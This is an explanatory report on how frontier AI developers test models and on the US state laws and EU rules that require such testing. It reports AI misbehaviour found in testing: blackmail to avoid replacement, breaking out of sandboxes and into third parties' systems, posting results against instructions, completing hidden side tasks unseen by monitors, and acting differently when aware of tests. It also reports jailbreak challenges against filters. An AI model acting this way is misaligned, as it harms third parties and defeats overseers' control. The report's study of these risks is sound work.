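# Safety testing inside frontier AI companies and the laws that require it

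## What is safety testing of a frontier AI model, and who must do it?

Safety testing of a frontier AI model examines what serious harm the model could do, how it tends to behave, and whether the protections around it work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company that trains the model (its developer) does most of the testing, largely with methods it chose. Before 2025, the law required hardly any of this testing in the United States or Europe. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since changed that, but they differ widely in how much freedom they give a developer to decide what counts as enough.

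### Models, developers and release

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need to run continuously for about 116 days to reach the threshold.

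A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to reach that size, so it can qualify before it has a finished model to test. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The main one is to publish a safety framework, a document describing which risks the developer tests for, which results trigger protective measures, and who decides.

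Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving the model to an outside group mainly for evaluation does not count, and neither does internal use by the developer's own staff. A model can be in internal use for weeks or months before its public release, so a test timed to the release date comes too late for anything that goes wrong in that period. SB 53 therefore also requires a large frontier developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's rules centre on placing a model on the market, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* also mentions models in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

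Under the American laws, the testing concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading the control of its developer or user. Information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere does not count, so testers need to know what a model adds to existing sources such as textbooks.

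The EU's term, "systemic risk", is wider than California's and includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), by Miles Kodama and Michael Chen of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the two regimes for laboratory staff. According to the paper, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice (a document describing one way to comply with the AI Act) must assess harmful manipulation, which is not on California's list. They must also assess cyber offence in general, which includes models that only help a human hacker. California's clause is limited to attacks without human oversight.

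### Four activities that share a name

People use "testing" for at least four activities, and a good result in one of them is weak evidence about the others.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In April 2025 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22% of the questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. This is strong evidence that the model has knowledge that used to be scarce, but weaker evidence that a novice could make a pathogen with its help, since laboratory work also requires equipment, materials and practical skill.

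Other tests measure how a model tends to behave when nobody has told it to misbehave. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had the model act as an office assistant at a fictional company. Emails in the scenario revealed that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. The result shows that the model could resort to blackmail, but not how often it would do so in ordinary office work, because Anthropic had built the scenario to leave it few other ways of avoiding replacement.

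Red-teaming of safeguards means trying to get past the measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse requests or filtering its answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method of getting past a prototype filter to draw out answers to ten forbidden questions. In roughly 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 participants failed to find one. Anthropic then put a revised version online in February 2025 as a public challenge, and within about a week four people had passed all eight of its levels. The versions differed, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume a safeguard is unbreakable because one group of testers failed to break it.

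Safety testing also covers the security around the model. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. In a typical exercise, a company might give a hired team an ordinary employee's laptop and login and see whether the team can get the weights off the company's servers. Signatories of the Code of Practice must at least protect against insiders and against outside attackers other than states. According to Kodama and Chen, insiders include a model that copies itself off the company's servers.

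Confusing these activities leads to wrong conclusions. A model that refuses every question about toxins will score near zero on a test of toxin knowledge because it refuses, and someone who later removes the refusals may find that the model had the knowledge all along. This is why Kodama and Chen list a version of the model with minimal guardrails among the things evaluators may need under the Code.

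### Why a model is unlike a bridge or a drug

Nobody writes a specification for a frontier model comparable to those used in testing bridges or drugs. A bridge engineer knows what load the bridge must carry, across what span and in what winds, and can calculate how it should respond before anyone drives over it. A drug trial has a molecule, a dose and a condition to treat. Developers train a frontier model by adjusting an enormous number of weights until it predicts text well and scores highly on practice tasks, and they find out afterwards what abilities came with that. Some abilities appear only when a user tries something the testers never thought of.

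The range of uses makes testing harder. One model drafts contracts, debugs software and explains organic chemistry. Testers can try only a sample of the requests it will receive, and the dangerous ones are rare and come from people who try to hide their intent. A model that fails at a task alone may also succeed once someone connects it to a search engine or a code interpreter. And a model may recognise that it is being tested.

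A regulator can compare a drug's benefits and harms for a named use, but a general-purpose model has no named use for which to make that comparison. Drug trials also leave gaps, since doctors prescribe medicines for purposes the trials never covered, and some side effects emerge only after millions of people have taken a drug.

This helps explain why the laws rely on computing power, which a developer can estimate before training begins. Computing power is an imperfect stand-in for ability, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, therefore provides for changing the threshold over time and supplementing it with capability benchmarks. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to update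 the state's definitions.

### From promises to law

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. That October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their red-teaming results to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. California's first attempt at a statute, SB 1047, was vetoed that year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) calls its "pared-back successor", on September 29, 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act late in 2025. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with a law modeled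 on the other two, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require a yearly independent audit. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026.

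The statutes wrote into law much of what the companies were already doing. California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all reported consistently or sufficiently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, on publishing such frameworks. No equivalent federal law is in force, but members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require testing, on July 23, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026).

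| Law | Training computation | Annual revenue for the heavier duties | Start of main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | January 1, 2028, for the framework and yearly audit |
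| EU, AI Act (systemic-risk tier) | More than 10^25 operations | No revenue test | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

Few companies meet the American criteria. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number under SB 53 at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The two states' criteria match partly by design. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment substituted California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish basic facts about each new model and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it need not publish a framework or summaries of its risk assessments.

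The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate models below it. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini.

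### What would make a test adequate?

The phrase "appropriate safety testing" appears in none of the provisions that set the duties in these laws, and the American provisions barely mention testing. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capability and how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same list but requires the description to be "in detail". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor following "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" reports whether the developer has "substantially complied".

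The EU AI Act comes closer, since Article 55 requires model evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including "adversarial testing" (red-teaming). A company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to Kodama and Chen, the Code of Practice gives some detail on what "adequate" means, listing access to the model, documentation, computing power and staff, with at least twenty business days of access recommended before release. The nearest match to the missing phrase is "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", but Article 51 uses it for deciding whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier.

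These terms reflect three different ideas of what makes a test adequate. The first is that the developer followed its own plan. SB 53 relies heavily on this idea, and a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The second is that the test meets a standard set outside the company, as in Article 55. The third is that the developer did as much as a careful company would have done in the same position. California and New York both mention "due care" proportional to foreseeable risk, but only in their legislative findings, which explain the purpose of the law and carry no penalty of their own. The general law of negligence gives this idea more force.

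A developer can meet one of these three standards without meeting the others. Suppose a developer's framework promises a single biology quiz, given to the version of the model that the public will use. The model refuses half the questions and scores below the threshold, and the developer releases it. The developer has followed its plan. But an evaluator applying the state of the art would object that the score doesn't separate questions the model couldn't answer from questions it refused, and a careful company might well have spent another week testing a version that doesn't refuse. Now suppose a competitor promises five demanding tests, runs four of them better than anyone else in the industry, and skips the fifth because of a deadline. The competitor has far better evidence about its model, but it would be the one in breach if companies were judged only on whether they followed their own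 plans.

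## How do developers test a model before release?

A developer first works out how the model, or someone using it, could cause serious harm. The developer then decides how much dangerous ability it will accept without extra safeguards, chooses tests that approximate the real danger, and runs them on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. If the results come close to the limit, the developer adds safeguards, has people try to break them, and decides who can use the model. Almost every step depends on judgement, mostly by the developer's own employees.

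### From a path to harm to a threshold

Testing starts with threat modelling, which company staff usually do with outside specialists in biology or computer security. For a biological attack, they list the steps an attacker would have to complete: choose an agent, obtain it, grow it, keep it stable and release it. Then they ask where an attacker would most likely get stuck, because a model adds danger only if it helps with a step that would otherwise have stopped someone. A model might give a beginner that kind of help by diagnosing a failed cell culture from a photo.

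Next, developers decide how much help with dangerous tasks is too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the two, "with some uncertainty". Neither definition contains a number, so someone still has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which experts count as scarce.

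Anthropic's threshold for AI research is numerical and concerns AI doubling the rate of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace fit into one. Readers noticed that the February 2026 wording could refer to either AI abilities overall or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant abilities overall. The two can differ greatly because researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments to run.

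Developers can also change a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic said it changed the weapons threshold in May to track the threat more closely. That may well be right, but a company that revises its own limits as its models approach them is in an awkward position. Outsiders have to compare the old and new wording to see whether the limit became looser.

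### Drawing out what a model can do

Testers can't ask volunteers to carry out dangerous tasks such as making a bioweapon with a model's help, so they use proxies such as exam questions, harmless laboratory work and copies of computer networks. A specialist team inside the company usually chooses and runs these tests, and has to judge how much of the real task each one leaves out.

Developers also have to draw out the model's best performance during testing, a process they call elicitation. Anthropic trains a "helpful-only" version of each model, without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Testers give the model tools such as a code interpreter, let it reason at length and let it try more than once. The number of tries can matter most. If a model solves a task on 10% of single tries, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.9^20, or about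 88%.

Which of those figures applies depends on whether an attacker can tell which attempt worked. Someone breaking into a server knows immediately, so 88% is more relevant. Someone with 20 different protocols for growing a virus might need months in a laboratory to find the one that works.

Elicitation is never complete, since testers can always try another prompt or build a better tool. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N sampling (taking several answers and keeping the best) and having the model reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated what the model could do. But a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried about as hard as a determined attacker would.

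### Biology and chemistry

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions. The changelog to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 shows that the company used SecureBio's virology questions as evidence on CB-1. For CB-2, which concerns original work, Anthropic tests whether a model can do research whose answers aren't in a textbook. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to predict which altered protein shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would still package genetic material. Automated tests like these are easy to repeat on every new model, but they don't cover laboratory work.

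Trials with people measure more directly how much a model adds to what they could do without it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had the model without its safeguards. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, and the group with the model scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

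*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research organisation Active Site, describes a trial of whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work, which is harder than planning it. The 153 participants attempted tasks similar to the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Laboratory trials are the best kind of evidence available on the question, but they can easily last longer than a model stays at the frontier. This one took place in the summer of 2025, and the models in it are now far out of date.

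### Cyber

Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. In harder versions, the system is a simulated network of several machines, so the model must find a way in, steal a password, move to the next machine and keep track of what it has done.

Other tests use flaws in real software. Anthropic's tests for Mythos 5.1 included one built on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs in open-source programs, and one built on version 147 of the Firefox browser. Using real software avoids the concern that a simulated network is too easy, but a model may have read about a published flaw during training. Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so testers who want to rule out the possibility that it remembers a flaw need ones that became public later. Simulated networks avoid this problem, but they usually lack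 defenders who notice the attack and respond.

These tests can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a capture-the-flag exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its release safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

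Four other incidents had a different cause. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it got into third parties' systems. Containment has to be stronger than usual when testers switch off safeguards to measure a model's full ability, but in these cases it was weaker.

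### AI research

Developers test how well a model can do AI research because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could shorten the time available to make them safe. The basic method is to give the model long tasks to complete without help. METR, for example, times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model that reliably finishes tasks that take people ten minutes and fails at those that take a day is useful to a researcher but can't replace one.

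Task scores are weak evidence of whether a whole company is progressing faster, so Anthropic combines several kinds of evidence. For Mythos 5.1, it listed the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, tracked internal measures of research speed, and checked whether an index combining many benchmarks was rising faster than its previous trend. A sharp acceleration might mean that AI had begun to drive the progress, or that the company had bought more chips. Distinguishing these explanations requires estimating what would have happened without the AI.

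### Misbehaviour

Testers check for misbehaviour by putting the model in situations that give it a reason or an opportunity to misbehave. They might give it a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, or leave a password where it can find it. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit does this on a large scale. One AI system invents scenarios and plays the user, and another scores the transcripts for deception, cooperation with misuse and other problems. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall on this audit than Claude Opus 5, but better than Mythos 5.

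Testers also measure whether a model could hide misbehaviour if it tried. In SHADE-Arena, they give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then see whether it can complete both without a monitoring system detecting it. Mythos 5.1 was among the best at completing covert side tasks of the models Anthropic had tested, which the company took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

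Choosing the scenarios is the hard part. Extreme scenarios, like the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4, reveal little about ordinary use, while mild ones may produce no misbehaviour in thousands of runs.

### Reading a result against the threshold

A test is most useful when the model fails it. If a model can't answer the test questions or break into the test network even when given every advantage, the developer can reasonably conclude that it lacks the ability. A high score is harder to interpret because the test is easier than the real task. When models pass every available test, the developer loses its simplest way of ruling out danger.

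This has already happened in several areas. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation on a test of running an online influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models were already scoring close to the maximum and the test's targets were simulated people. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out its AI research threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

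One response is to assume that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI did this for biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and for cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, without definitive evidence that either model had reached it. If the assumption is wrong, the developer has added unnecessary safeguards, which does little harm compared with releasing a model without safeguards it needs.

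Developers also compare a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies partly on the finding that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the fact that Claude Fable 5 was already more capable than Opus 5. This approach saves a lot of work, and it is sound as long as the first assessment was sound. But small improvements can add up to a large change over a long series of models, so someone has to assess a model directly against the threshold from time to time.

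### Safeguards and the people who attack them

Engineers then build protections to match the risk. Anthropic's 2024 plan had four layers: checks on who gets access, filters that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring for suspicious patterns afterwards, and a procedure for closing newly discovered gaps. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic had a weaker model answer the queries its filters flagged as risky, which happened in under 5% of sessions.

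Staff and hired outsiders then look for "jailbreaks", methods of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The worst kind works on almost any forbidden question, is easy to share and leaves the model's abilities intact. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by severity and found no critical ones for Fable 5.1.

Test results depend on whether attackers face the model alone or the model with its production safeguards, such as filters. Without those safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. Users don't see most of this difference when the filters work, but the model's own refusals matter a great deal if someone gets around the filters.

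Tighter filters stop more attacks but also block more legitimate work, such as a hospital's security team checking its own software. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests.

The last step is the release decision, which is rarely a plain yes or no. Anthropic gave only a limited set of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, described in its April *System Card* (2026). Two months later, it released Fable 5 with strong filters to everyone and offered the same model with fewer restrictions to a small vetted group.

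### Five companies' frameworks

The companies describe these steps in their safety frameworks. They revise these documents often, so each row below is dated, and a newer edition may apply to a model released after that date.

| Framework | Main risk areas | What a threshold looks like | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misaligned models | A model could replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon | Company leadership; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external review |
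| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | "High": meaningful help for a novice making a known biological threat | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | "Critical capability levels", with an alert set to go off earlier | Internal governance councils |
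| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Cyber, chemical and biological weapons | "Critical": the model would uniquely enable a listed catastrophe | A leadership team |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Staff assigned as owners of each risk |

The companies' thresholds differ most in what they measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google consider what a model could do for an attacker. Meta considers whether the model would make a particular catastrophe possible. xAI's figure measures how the finished product behaves, and the company set a similar one for honesty, under which the model should lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. An outsider can check xAI's numbers in an afternoon, but a model that refuses 96% of dangerous questions passes no matter how much it knows.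 Thresholds based on ability address the right danger, but whether a model has reached them is much more open to dispute.

The frameworks also differ on when to test again. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished a round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties tests to new frontier models and to updates that bring an unexpectedly large jump in ability, and Google's requires a further assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities. Testing on a schedule has the advantage of covering models that haven't changed, since someone may build better tools around a model after release and give it abilities that a company testing only at release will miss.

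Anthropic made the biggest known change of 2026. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it deploy a model that was far enough from the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards were ready. The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), introduced Risk Reports that assess the risk from all its deployed models together. The system card for each new model then explains how that model changes the assessment. In April the company added that it remained free to pause development even where the policy didn't require it. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request external review of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

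A combined report makes sense because risk comes from everything a company runs, not only its newest model. But outsiders have a harder time disputing the claim "low overall risk" than the claim "the required filter was missing on release day".

Competitors can also affect the decision. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

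### Claude Mythos 5.2, from test to decision

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which share the same underlying model, on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

To test whether the model had reached CB-2 in biology, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to produce research reports with its help, in one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without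 the model.

Those figures alone make the model look more able to replace experts than it was. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how new its ideas were. It could produce three weeks of work in two days, but the work would probably have failed in a laboratory. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had never said what result would have changed the answer. The numbers support the complaint. The estimated time saved nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, and nobody outside the company can tell how much further it must rise before Anthropic would change its answer.

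Cyber ability rose clearly between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the newer model a score of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7%, and 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, up from 78.3%. These scores influenced who could use which version of the model. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 kept its cyber filters, though in early tests they blocked 55% fewer requests than before. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as the previous model's, which is consistent with the drop if most of the requests the filters used to block were harmless.

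AI research produced the sharpest disagreement. A few days before Mowshowitz wrote, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had cleared Opus 5.5 partly because its internal measures showed that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. If the same standard applied in November, METR's central estimate was just below it and the top of its range was well above it. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. The dispute is partly about a distinction Anthropic drew in April between the pace of research work and the pace at which AI abilities grow. Speeding up the first doesn't automatically speed up the second by the same factor.

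To test behaviour, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, or isolated computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Pogorelec, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement since June is very large, but the difference from Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. One reason for caution is that internal readings linked awareness of being tested to the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, a system card figure cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

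Anthropic's alignment risk ratings did not follow the sandbox scores. The company first rated the risk of Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5, as very low. It raised the rating to low in August, after incidents in cyber testing had made it less certain. It kept that rating for Mythos 5.2, even though the newer model did about twelve times better in the sandbox. This was a reasonable response to a surprise, but accidents during testing changed the rating when the planned behaviour tests had not.

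### How long testing takes

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work for GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, and that some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. Former staff also objected that the company sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the tested and released versions were essentially the same.

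Automation saves time by letting a company run thousands of question sets and simulated break-ins at once, and a faster model finishes them sooner. But automation can't do much to shorten a laboratory trial or the weeks an expert may need to find an unexpected use for a model.

In 2026, Anthropic published system cards for major models on April 7, June 9, July 24, September 1, September 22 and November 9, an average of 43 days apart. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out only three weeks apart. With a gap that short, a company that gave evaluators the twenty business days recommended under the EU's Code of Practice would have to start testing the second model before releasing the first. The American statutes set no minimum testing period.

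## How are models tested during training and internal use?

A developer's staff usually start using a new model well before the company has finished testing it for release. OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 during the six months of safety work before its release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Some models may never be released, so tests tied to release would never be run on them. Developers therefore run some tests during training and before staff get access, though fewer outsiders check these tests than check the ones at release.

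### Why testing at release comes too late

An AI company's best model is often available only to its staff. It also tends to have more access than a public chatbot. A model used for programming inside the company can change the company's code and may be able to reach the systems that train and test other models. Some employees also use versions without the usual refusals and filters.

Delaney and colleagues describe two ways internal use could go wrong. The model could misbehave on its own initiative, or an employee could misuse or steal it. Either could lead to a biological or cyber attack, to someone copying the weights, or to sabotage of the company's research. Sabotage of research is more specific to internal use. For example, a model that helps prepare the training data for its successor could corrupt that data before there is a successor to test.

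METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms by outside users, and treats it as probably necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that training is hard to reverse. A company can stop misuse by withdrawing a public model or stopping its staff from using one, but if it halts a training run, the weights still exist and someone can still steal them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) similarly describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

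But internal use also exposes failures that tests miss, and it does so while the company has only a few users to watch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods and let a limited group of staff use. The model kept trying when it reached obstacles that had made earlier models give up. In one internal evaluation, it had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. The benchmark's own instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly.

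OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. The replay is decent evidence that OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about, but weaker evidence about the next persistent model, which may fail differently.

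### Testing a model that is still changing

During training, developers save copies of the model, called snapshots, and test them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' safety frameworks cover when evaluations happen, including during training and after release. Many frameworks also commit the company to halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the matching safeguards are ready. Developers can't repeat trials with human participants on every snapshot, so they have to judge from automated tests when a trial is worth running.

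Training and internal use can also overlap. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use later in its training. A review of one snapshot may therefore not apply to the one staff use a few weeks later.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the lower of two thresholds, "High", needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The rule for Critical models first became relevant in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It also cites the July attack in which OpenAI's research agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

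OpenAI had by then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. It would also halt a suspicious run if nobody cleared the alert within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The extra monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, which is a lot for a company to keep paying if its competitors don't.

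Two weeks later OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the threshold as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A test during development changed how the company handled the model before customers had it, which is how the framework is supposed to work.

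Outside testers may get access to a model later than the company's staff do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) records companies' answers to a survey question about whether external safety tests came before broad internal use. The answers included "before" and "after". Another answer was that external tests for cyber offence, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) came before broad internal use, but other external tests did not necessarily do so.

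### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, gives a fuller account of the company's process. The process has three stages, research, staff use and release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The review covers the model and the safeguards around it. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold back the release, according to a summary by 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

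OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, limiting what it can access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. Their relative importance changes as the model moves through development.

In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Frontier models train without internet access. A model at this stage may not have finished its safety training, and researchers may run it on a scale that no customer would. OpenAI gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Much of training also runs without a person reviewing each action.

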